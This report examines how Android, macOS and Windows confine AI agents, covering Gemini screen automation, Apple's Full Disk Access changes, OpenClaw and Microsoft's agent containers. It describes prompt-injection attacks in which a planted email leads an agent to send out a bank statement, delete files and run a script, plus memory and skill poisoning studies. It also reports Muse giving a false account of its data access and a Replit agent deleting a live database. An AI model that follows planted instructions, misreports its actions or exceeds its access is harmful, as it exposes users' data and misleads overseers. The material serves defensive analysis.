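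Developers decide which functions to offer, so a bank could let an assistant read a balance but not transfer money. In one early use, Gemini finds photos in Samsung's Gallery app and shows them in its own window. Messaging is more sensitive. *Building for the Intelligence System on Android* (McCullough, 2026) reported in May that Google was testing functions for sending messages and starting voice calls with KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app.

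Declaring a function makes an action easier to identify, but it does not establish who wanted the action. In an example from Google's overview, a user asks the assistant to find the noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The assistant searches the mail, reads her message and calls a function in another app. If a stranger had written the email, the same steps would put the stranger's text in the user's list. Google does not describe any confirmation that Android itself requires before a call, or anything like the risk metadata that Apple attaches to its schemas. Whether the user is asked to confirm therefore seems to depend on Gemini.

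### Operating the screen

The second route covers apps whose developers have declared nothing. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, only an assistant that the phone's manufacturer installed and that has a special permission can use this route. The assistant requests a session with up to six apps, and the system allows one session at a time. When the assistant first tries to use an app, Android shows a permission prompt. If the user agrees, the app opens on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant takes screenshots, works out what to do and simulates taps, swipes and typing.

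Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) presents this virtual window as a boundary, because Gemini can reach a limited set of apps "and not the rest of your device". Google chooses those apps. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found that Google's servers send phones a list of permitted apps, each paired with its developer's signing certificate, so a counterfeit version of a listed app would not qualify. On November 12 the list for the stable version of Android had 114 apps, up from six at launch in March, and a test version had 20 more.

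The list is a deterministic control, but it also excludes services that people may want to use. In India, Gemini can order from the delivery service Zomato but not from its rival Swiggy, which Google has not listed. When Siddiqui tried Zomato, Gemini found the restaurant, chose the dish and portion size, added a free dessert, and then left the payment to him. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* that Google extended the feature to the UK, India and Japan on November 10, but that it is still a beta for adults with certain recent phones.

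Users can choose to always allow screen automation, be asked every time or not allow it. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* says that during a task Gemini may hand control to the user to enter a password, sign in or complete a payment, and that it "aims to ask" before it sends a message or changes a delivery address. In May, Google promised in *Android’s Agentic Future* to add settings for individual apps later in the year.

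Google has put more effort into letting users see what Gemini is doing. They can watch the virtual screen live, stop the task or take over. If they switch to something else, a notification they cannot dismiss stays at the top of the screen. Google also plans a history of which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) found a page for agents in the privacy settings of an August test version, but the page did not yet list any.

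Google calls user monitoring the most important protection against the risks of screen automation, but it also promotes the feature as running in the background while people use their phones for other things. The feature saves little effort if users have to watch every tap, but they may miss a harmful one if they don't. The permanent notification helps somewhat by showing that Gemini is working, but it doesn't show what Gemini has just typed.

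Screenshots raise a privacy question even without an attack. Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* describes a notice in a pre-release version of the Google app. According to the notice, trained reviewers look at screenshots of Gemini's interactions with other apps if the user leaves the Keep Activity setting on.

### Why screen operation is harder to limit

A call to a declared function, like a call to an App Intent, names the action, so ordinary code can block every "send message" call or allow messages only to recipients on a list. A tap on the screen doesn't identify the action, because the same tap might add a dish to the basket, accept a new address or pay for the order, depending on what the app is showing. To enforce a rule about payments, the system first has to recognise payment pages, which differ between apps and change without notice.

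If a model has to recognise when confirmation is needed, the safeguard is only as reliable as the model's reading of the page. Google does not specify how much of this work it leaves to Gemini, and its promises vary. On its store page *Task Assistance with Gemini*, Google assures customers that Gemini "never spends your money" until they tap to confirm. Google's help page, which is the safer guide, lists buying something without permission among the mistakes Gemini could make and warns that a planted instruction could lead it to place an order without confirmation.

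Operating apps through the screen also gives the assistant more to misuse. Developers declare only a few functions for it to call, but through the screen it can do almost everything the user could do in the app, such as editing the account or chatting with a driver. Screenshots also expose the assistant to more untrusted text, because they include any reviews, advertisements and messages on the page. A function can return just a restaurant's name and opening hours, although one that searches the user's mail will still return text written by strangers.

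The virtual window limits where Gemini can tap but does not remove what it has already read. Suppose Gemini is planning the business dinner with an email about Mike's affair already in the conversation, and it opens a booking app in the virtual window. It cannot open the mail app from there, but it could type a sentence about the affair into the special requests box without leaving the permitted app.

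If an app has a direct connection to Gemini, Google has Gemini use that instead of operating the screen, which is harder to control. The list of apps also matters more as it grows. It already includes Outlook, Teams and Slack, though Siddiqui found that automation does not yet work for every listed app, and that Outlook and Word do not support it. A food app gives Gemini access to restaurant descriptions and a shopping basket, while a mail app would give it private messages, text from strangers and a send button, all inside one approved window.

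### Planted instructions on the open web

The calendar study shows what a capable attacker could do but doesn't measure how many people are trying. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 23, 2026) offers some evidence from public web pages. Google searched for phrases typical of prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive of English-language websites whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Gemini then assessed whether the suspicious text belonged on the page, and people reviewed the results. Most initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it.

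Some of the genuine cases were pranks, such as invisible text that told an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted assistants to include useful context in their summaries, and others tried to get their business recommended over competitors. Some wanted to keep agents away, and one site sent them to a page that never finished loading. Google classed a smaller group as malicious because the text was meant to steal data or destroy files.

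Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in the malicious category rose by 32%. Google did not publish the number of cases behind that figure, so the increase could be a few pages or a great many. The quality of the attacks was low. Google found only a small number of attempts at data theft and did not see significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Its example of attempted theft came from a site owner running an experiment. Google also found commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, but considered the one it examined unlikely to work.

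This is somewhat reassuring about the public web in early 2026, but the archive leaves out most social media, and a search for familiar phrases can miss new ones. The search also could not have detected an attack like the one on Gemini, because calendar invitations do not appear on public pages. Google does not class attempts to promote a business as malicious, but they matter for personal agents. An agent choosing a restaurant for six people could follow such an instruction and book a worse one without anyone noticing. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because hijacked agents can now do more for attackers and attackers can use agents to reduce their own costs.

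## Full Disk Access on the Mac: asking the user

On phones, Apple and Google decide which assistants can read and act across other companies' apps. Mac users make that decision themselves. They can install an agent from outside the App Store and give it Full Disk Access, which removes most of the barriers between an app and the user's private data. In October 2026, Apple announced that it would make this permission harder to grant. A few days earlier, a journalist had accused Meta's agent, Muse, of reading his messages without that permission.

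### What the permission opens

The Mac's Files & Folders settings control access to one folder at a time. Full Disk Access covers the whole computer, including Mail, Messages and Safari data, Time Machine backups and some administrative settings (Shivam, 2026, *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*). An app cannot obtain Full Disk Access through an entitlement or its own code.

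The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) points out that, despite its name, Full Disk Access does not override ordinary file permissions, such as those that keep one user account out of another's files. According to a post quoted by Tsai in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, an attacker who controlled an app with Full Disk Access could also change the Mac's privacy settings, until macOS 27 moved the database that stores them to a place such apps cannot change.

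Apple says the permission exists so that backup apps, which have to copy everything, can work properly. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, calls this "nonsense". Only a handful of the apps with Full Disk Access on his MacBook Pro make backups. The others include a launcher, a news reader, Apple's image editor Pixelmator Pro and an American football game.

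Lists like his grow easily. When an app has trouble opening a folder, the simplest fix is often to give it access to the whole disk, and the app then keeps access it doesn't need. Developers have also had a convenient way to ask for this access. IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* describes how an app that tried and failed to read a protected file could then appear in the Full Disk Access list with its switch off. The developer only had to send the user to that screen and ask them to turn the switch on.

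Agent makers ask for Full Disk Access because people want to hand over chores that involve files and mail in many places. BGR's *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access* gives the examples of clearing out the Downloads folder and finding receipts in an inbox. An agent that needs a single Messages conversation may have to request access to the entire disk. In Green's dinner example, if Mike's allergy is mentioned only in Messages, another company's agent on the user's Mac would need Full Disk Access to find it. The agent would then also have access to the user's browsing history and the conversation about Mike's affair.

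An agent with Full Disk Access can read the same files as a backup program, but unlike the backup program, it can also act on their contents. If the agent opens a document with planted instructions, those instructions can direct it to any other file on the disk.

### The dispute over Muse

Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., tried Muse in September 2026, soon after Meta announced it, on an iPhone and a Mac mini he keeps for testing agents. He had been texting a podcast co-host about the new iPhone and his decision to keep last year's model when Muse suggested the subject would make a good article. Aten had not given Muse permission to read his messages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*.

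When Aten asked how it knew, Muse answered that its Mac app could read incoming notifications and had passed the information to the iPhone app. It said it had no access to his chat history. Aten then found that Muse was copying the Mac's Messages database and working up to row 187,462. He said Full Disk Access was off.

NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports that two Meta executives disputed this. Andy Stone said Muse could read messages only if the user had turned on both Full Disk Access and Muse's optional Messages connector. David Singleton added that even a bug in Muse could not get around these protections, and that Muse's own account of reading notifications was wrong.

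Reece (2026), an independent developer, tested part of Meta's argument in *Muse privacy and trust*. He added code to his own Mac app, which like Muse runs without a sandbox, to try to read the Messages database. macOS blocked the attempt. He then tried to reach the database indirectly by having his app control Terminal, which might already have Full Disk Access. macOS displayed a prompt asking him to approve this, and he thought Aten would have noticed such a prompt.

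Reece's test makes it unlikely that Muse read the database without the permission, but he ran it with his own app on his own machine. He acknowledges that it is very hard to establish afterwards what happened on Aten's. The permission may have been on at some point without Aten realising it, which would fit both the copied database and Reece's result.

Another possibility is a bug in macOS, which enforces the permission. Singleton's assurance covered only bugs in Muse. Mysk's *CVE-2026-28910* documents a flaw that let an attacker's code read protected files even after the user had clicked "Don't Allow". The security researchers at Mysk reported it on October 17, 2025, and Apple fixed it in macOS 26.4 on March 24, 2026. There is no evidence that Muse exploited a flaw of this kind.

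If Meta is right, Aten, a technology journalist testing an agent on a computer set aside for the purpose, did not know what he had allowed it to read. If Aten is right, the boundary failed. Asking the agent did not help in either case, because by Meta's own account it gave a false explanation. A user in Aten's position needs the operating system's record of which app opened which data and when.

### From the October warning to macOS 27.3

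On October 2, Apple warned on its developer site that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that could expose users' files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this. The warning did not mention Muse. Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (2026) notes that Apple also raised the privacy of the people users write to, and that it gave no date or details. Voorhees accepted the concern about agents but worried that Apple might go on to limit the permission to certain kinds of app.

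The second test version of macOS 27.3, released on November 16, still lets users give any app access to the whole disk, but makes limited access the easier choice. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) reports that when a user adds an app, the default button is "Choose Folders". Apple's support page says that if the user chooses particular folders, "system protections stay in place for the rest of your data".

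To grant an app everything, a user must click "Bypass System Protections" and then a red OK button for each type of data the app could reach. The powers that the user must approve one by one include reading, changing, deleting and exporting all data, and viewing hidden and recently deleted photos. The user can turn on Full Disk Access only after these approvals, and must then enter a password and confirm the change. From then on, the app's entry in the Files & Folders settings carries a red stop sign. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* quotes the new screen's warning that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app.

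Apple also changed the permission that lets one program operate another. It was called Accessibility for years because assistive tools such as screen readers depend on it, but window managers and automation tools use it too. macOS 27 renamed it Device Control and Data Access. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* reports that version 27.3 splits it into two settings. Accessibility is now for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override is for apps that control other apps or run automated tasks. The second setting lets the user choose which apps an agent may control, for example Mail but not Messages.

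Users can also require an app to ask each time it needs access. macOS shows an indicator in the menu bar while an app is using the override setting to operate another app. This would have helped Aten only a little, since an app can read the Messages database directly without controlling Messages.

The new controls differ in how much they depend on the user's attention.

| Control | What it restricts | If the user clicks without reading |
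|---|---|---|
| Choosing folders | Which protected files the app can open | It still helps, because it is the default |
| Choosing apps | Which other apps the app can control | It helps only if the user picks a short list |
| Asking every time | How long each approval lasts | The user approves each request out of habit |
| Warnings and password | Nothing once the user agrees | The extra steps may make the user reconsider |
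| Menu bar indicator | Nothing | The user may notice unexpected activity later |

Developers of backup and assistive software can apply for an entitlement that gives new installations the same experience as before. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* reports that known backup and assistive apps keep their existing behaviour for now without the entitlement, and that Apple will publish further details. An entitlement suits this purpose because Apple can tie the exception to an app it has identified, but it also leaves Apple to decide what counts as backup or assistive software.

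The changes apply only to new requests. In a November notice that Tsai quotes, Apple told developers that all permissions users granted earlier "will remain in effect". Someone who gave an agent Full Disk Access in September will keep it on after updating unless they change it in settings. Revoking every grant would have broken many working apps, including people's backups. But the users who have already given an agent full access are also the most exposed, and the new screens do not appear for access already granted.

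As of early December 2026, macOS 27.3 was still in testing. Apple released a third public beta on December 1, according to MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* expected the finished version within the month. It also found that the third beta had removed some hidden switches that let testers disable the new protections. In another change, the button for adding an app now lists apps that recently asked for access, which makes granting it easier.

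### The cost to ordinary Mac software

Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, was relieved by the November version. Other developers and testers were less happy, mainly because the new screens apply to many apps unrelated to AI.

Tsai considers it a crucial problem that an app still cannot tell the system which folders it needs. The app has to tell the user, in its own window or instructions, to open System Settings, find the right folders and click through the confirmations. It cannot check afterwards which folders the user chose. A careful developer who wants access to only one folder therefore has to explain more than before, while one who wants access to everything can simply tell users to click past the warnings.

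The developer Wojciech Kulik counted nine clicks to grant the override permission, a process that used to be fairly simple. He also criticised the warnings for confusing what an app receives with what a malicious app might do, as the German site ifun.de reported in December 2026 in *macOS 27.3: Apples neue Warnhinweise führen in die Irre*. The warnings mention personal files, browsing history and bank websites where the user has logged in, but the permission does not directly open protected files or let an app record the screen. Apple shows the same text for apps from the Mac App Store, whose sandbox greatly limits their control over other programs.

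Kulik's objection matters for users as well as developers. If a utility that moves windows triggers the same alarm as an agent that reads all of the user's mail, the alarm does little to help people tell which of the two is dangerous. The menu bar indicator has a similar weakness, because people soon stop noticing something that is nearly always on. Early testers on Reddit complained that the indicator appears whenever an app uses the permission and that they cannot dismiss it, even for window managers they approved long ago.

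Developers would prefer narrower permissions to more warnings. Another ifun.de report, *macOS 27.3: Entwickler kritisieren Apples neue Zugriffsabfragen* (2026), lists their proposals, which include read-only access, grants that expire after a set time and folders that stay off limits whatever else the user allows. A program that searches for files by name, for instance, needs to know where files are but not what they contain. Read-only access would also suit many agents. With it, a manipulated or mistaken agent could still leak a document but could not delete it.

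### Whether people read what they approve

Apple says it wants users to "make informed decisions about their own data and privacy". Research on earlier permission screens suggests that this is difficult for users. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues (2012) studied the list of permissions that Android then showed users before they installed an app. They surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list, and only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about its meaning. Android has since moved many of these decisions to prompts shown while an app is running, so the figures describe an older design.

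People do not ignore every warning, however. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used data from browsers to measure responses to more than 25 million security warnings. When the browser could not verify a site's secure connection, users continued in 70% of cases in Chrome but only 33% in Firefox. The browsers differed in more than the design of their warnings, so design may not explain the whole gap, but the result gives some support to Apple's decision to make the screen alarming.

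Agents can also produce too many prompts. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products, including the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual operations. A single request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file change or command. They argue that users become "OK-button machines". As evidence, they cite a click-through rate of more than 90% for browser warnings, well above what Akhawe and Felt measured. They report no data of their own on what users of agents approve.

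Most of what a coding agent asks to do is probably harmless, so even an attentive user would approve nearly every request. A high approval rate therefore wouldn't by itself show that users are inattentive. It would be more useful to measure the share of harmful requests that users approve when these are mixed in with dozens of routine ones.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless want to keep people involved. They argue that a second model that judges whether an action matches the user's wishes can also be misled by planted text, and that it has to infer wishes the user never wrote down. None of the 21 products relies on such a judgement alone. But the most common ways to reduce the number of prompts also weaken the protection they provide. A user who clicks "always allow" widens the agent's access, and these products offer no systematic way to narrow it again.

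Prompting the user works better for Full Disk Access than for a coding agent's commands, because the user decides once, when installing the app, and has time to think. The option to ask every time loses this advantage. It suits an agent that needs a folder once a week, but if an agent opens files all day, the user would soon be approving requests without thinking.

Even a user who reads Apple's screen carefully can't make an informed decision. They may understand that the agent can export all of their data, but they can't know which future email will contain instructions to do it. They agree to trust a company such as Meta or OpenAI, and a successful injection gives the same access to a stranger they never considered.

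The decision also affects people who never see the screen. Mike wrote something to a friend in confidence, and the friend's click on a Mac determines whether an agent can read it. Apple acknowledged this in October, but no prompt on the friend's Mac can get Mike's consent.

### What a narrower grant does without the user's attention

A limit on folders or apps keeps working after the user has forgotten about it, so the user has to make one sensible choice at the start rather than recognise an attack later. If an agent may open only a folder of receipts, macOS refuses any request for the Messages database, whether it comes from the user, a planted instruction or the agent's own mistake. Wang and colleagues contrast a rule like this, which ordinary code can check instantly, with asking a model whether reading a certain file is relevant to the task.

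Narrow limits also help prevent accidents. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a configuration that let the agent change the live system while doing development work. A tighter limit would have prevented the damage even if the permission prompts had been read carelessly.

The Mac has a way to grant access without a warning. The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) distinguishes consent, where an app asks and the user answers, from intent, where the user's own action shows what they want. When someone picks a file in an app's Open window, macOS treats the choice as permission for that file only, so there is no separate question to misunderstand. An agent could work this way for a task such as summarising a contract, but not for the dinner, where it has to find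 the right conversation itself.

The size of the smallest grant therefore matters. In November, before the second beta appeared, IBTimes UK reported that it was unclear whether an early version of the folder controls could grant access to the Messages folder alone. If the finished version cannot, an assistant that works with messages will still need access to the whole disk. If it can, the user can share messages without sharing browsing history and photos, but the agent will still see every conversation, because Messages keeps them in one database.

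An agent with narrower access can still be attacked through whatever it can reach. A user who allows Mail but not Messages protects their messages, but an inbox alone can supply the whole lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The new settings determine which files an app can open and which apps it can control, but none that Apple has described limits where the app sends what it reads.

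## OpenClaw and Windows: the user's authority or a separate account

The new Mac settings limit which files an app can open, but the app still runs as the user. Windows programs also run as the user by default. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains that a program inherits the permissions of the account that started it, as do any commands an agent runs. Unless something else restricts it, an agent can therefore read, change and delete almost anything its user can. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that spread in early 2026, runs with its user's permissions by default. Microsoft has built an alternative for Windows that gives the agent its own account.

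### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw's developers published its first code in November 2025. By May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on the code-sharing site GitHub, with more than 360,000 stars, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026).

People talk to OpenClaw through messaging apps such as Telegram, WhatsApp and Discord. A component called the gateway receives each message and checks whether the sender may use the agent. The agent can also start work at scheduled times. The user chooses the language model, which can run commands on the computer, edit files, browse the web or send email.

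OpenClaw keeps its memory and personality in text files, which it loads at the start of every session and can rewrite as it learns about the user. Users can also add skills, which are packages of written instructions for a task. A skill may include programs.

OpenClaw's developers assume in their security documentation that each gateway serves one trusted user. By default, the agent can run commands on that user's computer without asking for approval. The developers call this default "intentional UX", meaning they chose it for convenience. They also warn that no setup is perfectly secure, and recommend a separate operating-system account or computer for each gateway.

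OpenClaw's developers usually close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also bypasses a barrier such as a sandbox or an approval rule. This fits their design, but with the default settings a planted email can do great damage without breaking any rule that OpenClaw enforces, because the agent, like Hardy's compiler, would be using permissions it had.

### An email that sent out a bank statement

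In Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026), a journalist tried such an attack on himself. He installed OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, with a throwaway Gmail account and fake documents. He used an 8-billion-parameter version of the Qwen3 model that he could run at home. A scheduled job prompted the agent every five minutes to find an unread email, read it and summarise it.

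He then emailed the agent from an unfamiliar address, asking it to find some bank details and send them back. About a minute later, he received a fake bank statement as an attachment. The email had not named a file or explained how to reply. According to the logs, the model had listed the contents of the Documents folder, picked out the statement and worked out how to send it.

The agent complied with two further emails, which did more damage. One asked it to delete the Documents folder to help hide a birthday surprise, and the other asked it to download and run a script to fix an unspecified computer problem.

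The gateway's sender check did not help, because the scheduled job had started the agent and the attacker's text arrived later as tool output. A list of people who may give the agent orders does not restrict who can write the text it reads.

The test shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. A single tester ran it on small, cheap models and reported no success rates. GPT-4o mini was as compliant as Qwen3, but GPT-5 nano asked for confirmation before completing the tasks. Two Gemini Flash models would not delete documents or run scripts without confirmation. They started looking for the financial documents, but the tester reached his usage limit before he could see whether they would send them. Stronger models have appeared since, and these results don't show how often they would fail.

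Even the more cautious models created a privacy problem. GPT-5 nano read the financial documents before it asked for confirmation, so OpenAI received their contents even though the attacker received nothing.

### Poisoned memory and malicious skills

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw more systematically in *Your Agent, Their Asset*. They connected a live copy on a Mac mini to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files, and ran it with four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their 12 scenarios included leaking financial data, issuing unauthorised refunds and deleting files. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action without asking for confirmation or clarification.

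The researchers first sent requests without tampering with the agent, and it carried out the harmful action in 10% to 37% of cases, depending on the model. They then altered the agent's stored files in one session and made the request in a later one. A false memory, for example, could make an unauthorised refund look routine.

| What the researchers altered | Average success across four models | Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model |
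|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.6% | 10.0% |
| The agent's memory | 74.4% | 44.2% |
| Its personality, rules or profile of the owner | 64.3% | 33.1% |
| Its skills | 68.3% | 55.4% |

The test system sent its prompts through Telegram, as the owner would. The figures are therefore better evidence of what a poisoned agent will do than of how easily a stranger could poison it by email. They also suggest that lasting changes to an agent are much more dangerous than a single bad instruction. Apple's timer example involved one label that the model might read again later, whereas OpenClaw loads its memory into every session.

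Wang, Tu and colleagues also tried to protect these files by instructing the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing them. The average success rate of injections fell from 87% to 5%, so the instruction made attacks less likely to succeed but didn't rule them out. The agent also stopped making most of the legitimate updates that the researchers requested. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share it made fell from 100% to 0.5%. A personal assistant loses much of its usefulness if it can't update its memory.

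Skills add a supply-chain risk, in which the attack comes from software the user installs rather than from an email. According to Pirch and colleagues, marketplaces offer more than a million skills, and in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones. A skill's programs can run on the computer without the model ever inspecting them, so training the model to recognise attacks doesn't protect against those programs. Wang, Tu and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 a safety checklist to use before acting. The checklist cut the success rate of memory-poisoning attacks to 17.5%, but attacks using malicious skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time.

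An operating system can limit this kind of harm by blocking a skill's program from files that its account isn't allowed to read. By default, OpenClaw runs skills with the user's permissions, which removes most of this protection. OpenClaw's developers tell users to treat skill folders as trusted code, but that advice is hard to follow when choosing from a million skills written by strangers.

### Hardened versions of OpenClaw

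Pirch and colleagues used 16 attacks to compare OpenClaw with three similar agents that other developers had built with tighter limits. Some attacks began with a malicious skill, and others with a person who was allowed to message the agent. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Agent | File access | Network limits | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
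| OpenClaw | Whatever its user can reach, because the sandbox is off by default | None | 16 |
| NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a container | Only certain folders, some of them read-only | A gateway blocks connections that are not approved | 11 |
| IronClaw, rewritten with security as its main goal | Sandboxed tools can reach only a workspace folder | Sandboxed tools can reach only listed web addresses | 7, with 4 not applicable |
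| Nanobot, which has a deliberately small core | Restricted by a Linux sandbox that the researchers switched on | None | 7, with 1 not applicable |

The totals are a poor guide for choosing a personal agent. Several attacks tried to read or change the data of another person using the same agent, and OpenClaw's developers say they do not try to separate users who distrust one another. IronClaw did well partly because it lacks some features that the attacks used.

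NemoClaw's container prevented attackers from changing the agent's own code or settings and from stealing stored credentials, and NemoClaw was the only one of the four that blocked requests to arbitrary web addresses. Most of the attacks that still worked took place inside the container, which separated the agent from the computer but not the agent's parts from one another. A malicious skill could therefore read another skill's data or rewrite the agent's memory.

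IronClaw has a list of permitted addresses for its sandboxed tools, but Pirch and colleagues still got it to fetch addresses of their choosing. All four agents also sent messages to people the attacker selected, even though their designers built them mainly to reply to whoever contacted them. The researchers argue that egress controls must cover email, messaging, web browsing and commands, because an attacker who finds one route closed will use another.

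### A separate account on Windows

Microsoft announced its design, the agent workspace, in October 2025 and began releasing it to Windows testers the following month. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes giving each agent its own Windows account and session, much as if a second person had logged in. The agent can click and type on its own desktop while the user works, and has only limited access to what the user is doing.

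Windows already keeps people who share a computer out of each other's files, and it uses the same protection to restrict the agent's account. The agent cannot open most of the user's personal folders, but it can request access to six: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first test version, turning on the feature gave agents access to all six. By December 2025, Windows required the user's consent first, and the user could choose, for each agent, to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it.

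These choices apply to the six folders as a group, and an agent that gets access can both read and write to them. A user who wants help sorting holiday photos may therefore also expose tax returns in Documents. The agent can also reach any folder that is open to everyone who uses the computer, and by default it can use any app installed for all users.

Connectors are programs that link an agent to apps and system tools. By default, Windows runs registered connectors inside the workspace and asks the user before an agent uses them. The user can manage each agent's connectors on its settings page.

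A separate account also makes it easier to establish afterwards what an agent did. If an agent runs as the user, the system's records may not distinguish its actions from the user's. Microsoft's principles call for agents to keep logs that Windows can check against a tamper-evident record. Such a record would have helped settle the dispute over what Muse read on Aten's Mac. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw lacked one, and that an attacker could change their log files.

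Microsoft warns that prompt injection is still a risk in the workspace, because malicious content in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead to "data exfiltration or malware installation". The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so enables it for everyone who uses the computer.

Microsoft promised in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) to defend the workspace's boundaries under its usual criteria for fixing security flaws. An agent's escape from its account into the user's private folders would presumably count as such a flaw, but an agent that followed a planted instruction to misuse a folder the user had shared would not have crossed the boundary. Microsoft's position on such misuse is close to that of OpenClaw's developers, though Microsoft does provide a boundary between the agent and the user's private folders.

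The separate account has some awkward side effects. By default, the agent cannot use an app that the user installed only for their own account. When early testers shut down the computer, Windows could also warn them that someone else (the agent) was still using it.

### From preview to general release

The workspace was still a preview in December 2025. Microsoft then developed the idea into Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a set of tools developers can use to confine their agents. Microsoft introduced MXC in June 2026 and made it generally available on Windows 11 on October 7.

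Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes four kinds of container. Session containers are the closest to the original workspace, with a separate account, desktop and clipboard. Process containers are lighter and restrict the files and network addresses a program can reach, but don't give it its own desktop. A third kind runs Linux software. The fourth, still experimental, uses the computer's hardware to isolate risky work more strongly. Developers write a configuration file listing what an agent may use, and the agent cannot change its own permissions.

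If a developer makes the list too short, the agent can't do its job. Microsoft therefore offers a learning mode that blocks forbidden operations and records them, so the developer can see what the agent was missing. A permissive mode records the same operations but allows them. This is useful for testing, but those rules would not confine an agent left in that mode.

MXC protects only agents whose developers have adopted it, and only the parts of their work that the developers place in a container. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced that OpenClaw, one of these agents, could run its gateway and the component that carries out commands under MXC on Windows, but did not specify which kind of container they use. The kind of container determines whether they run within the user's environment, as in a process container, or under a separate account, as in a session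 container.

Companies will be able to set their own limits on top of the developer's. In October, *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that these controls would arrive "soon" for process containers.

### One hijacked mail task under both designs

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise new mail every morning and gives it permission to read and send mail. A stranger's email contains several planted instructions, and the model follows them all. The agent is either OpenClaw with its default settings or one that runs under a separate Windows account, where the user has not shared any personal folders.

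| Planted instruction | OpenClaw as the user | Agent with a separate account |
|---|---|---|
| Send the bank statement in Documents | Succeeds | Fails |
| Delete everything in Documents | Succeeds | Fails |
| Add a program that starts whenever the user logs in | Succeeds | Fails, though the agent may be able to change its own account |
| Add a false fact to the agent's memory | Succeeds | Succeeds if the agent can edit its memory |
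| Forward a private email to the stranger | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The separate account would have kept all three harms in the Android Authority test from reaching the user's files. The agent could still have run the downloaded script, but only with its own account's permissions. This protection is deterministic, so it would have worked equally well with the easily manipulated Qwen3 model and a stronger one. It would weaken as soon as the user shared the six folders, because the agent could then send or delete the bank statement as easily as OpenClaw did.

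A separate Windows account does not protect the mailbox, because the agent has signed in to it and the mail service treats the agent as the user. The stranger would still receive the forwarded email from the user's own address. If the user had once emailed the bank statement to an accountant, the agent could find it in the sent mail without access to the Documents folder. In Green's example, the email about Mike's affair would be equally exposed whether the agent ran under the user's Windows account or a separate one.

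Restricting the agent's network access would not block this route either, because the agent has to reach the mail server to do its job. A rule that blocks every other address would stop the agent from uploading the stolen email to the attacker's website, but the agent could still send it by email.

It would help to separate permission to read mail from permission to send it. An agent that only writes summaries does not need to send mail, and without that permission it could not forward anything. The mail service, or the connector that links the agent to it, would have to enforce this limit. However, the agent could then no longer answer an invitation or send one for the business dinner.

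The user could also give the agent its own email address and forward only the messages it needs. A hijacked agent could then expose only the forwarded mail, but the user would have to sort their mail first. OpenClaw's developers similarly recommend that agents shared by colleagues have dedicated accounts and never sign in to anyone's personal ones.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (2026) describes Microsoft tools for companies, announced in October, that give an agent only the access an approved task requires and withdraw it when the task ends. The tools also monitor agents for signs that they have departed from their task. If an agent that processes expenses reads suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated, the system could remove its power to approve expenses but still let it review them.

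For the morning summary, such a system could block outgoing mail from the start, which would stop the theft even if nobody noticed the planted instructions. But the dinner task requires sending mail, so the system would have to detect that one particular message was wrong, and the protection would again be probabilistic.

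## Meta's Muse: an isolated agent with legitimate access

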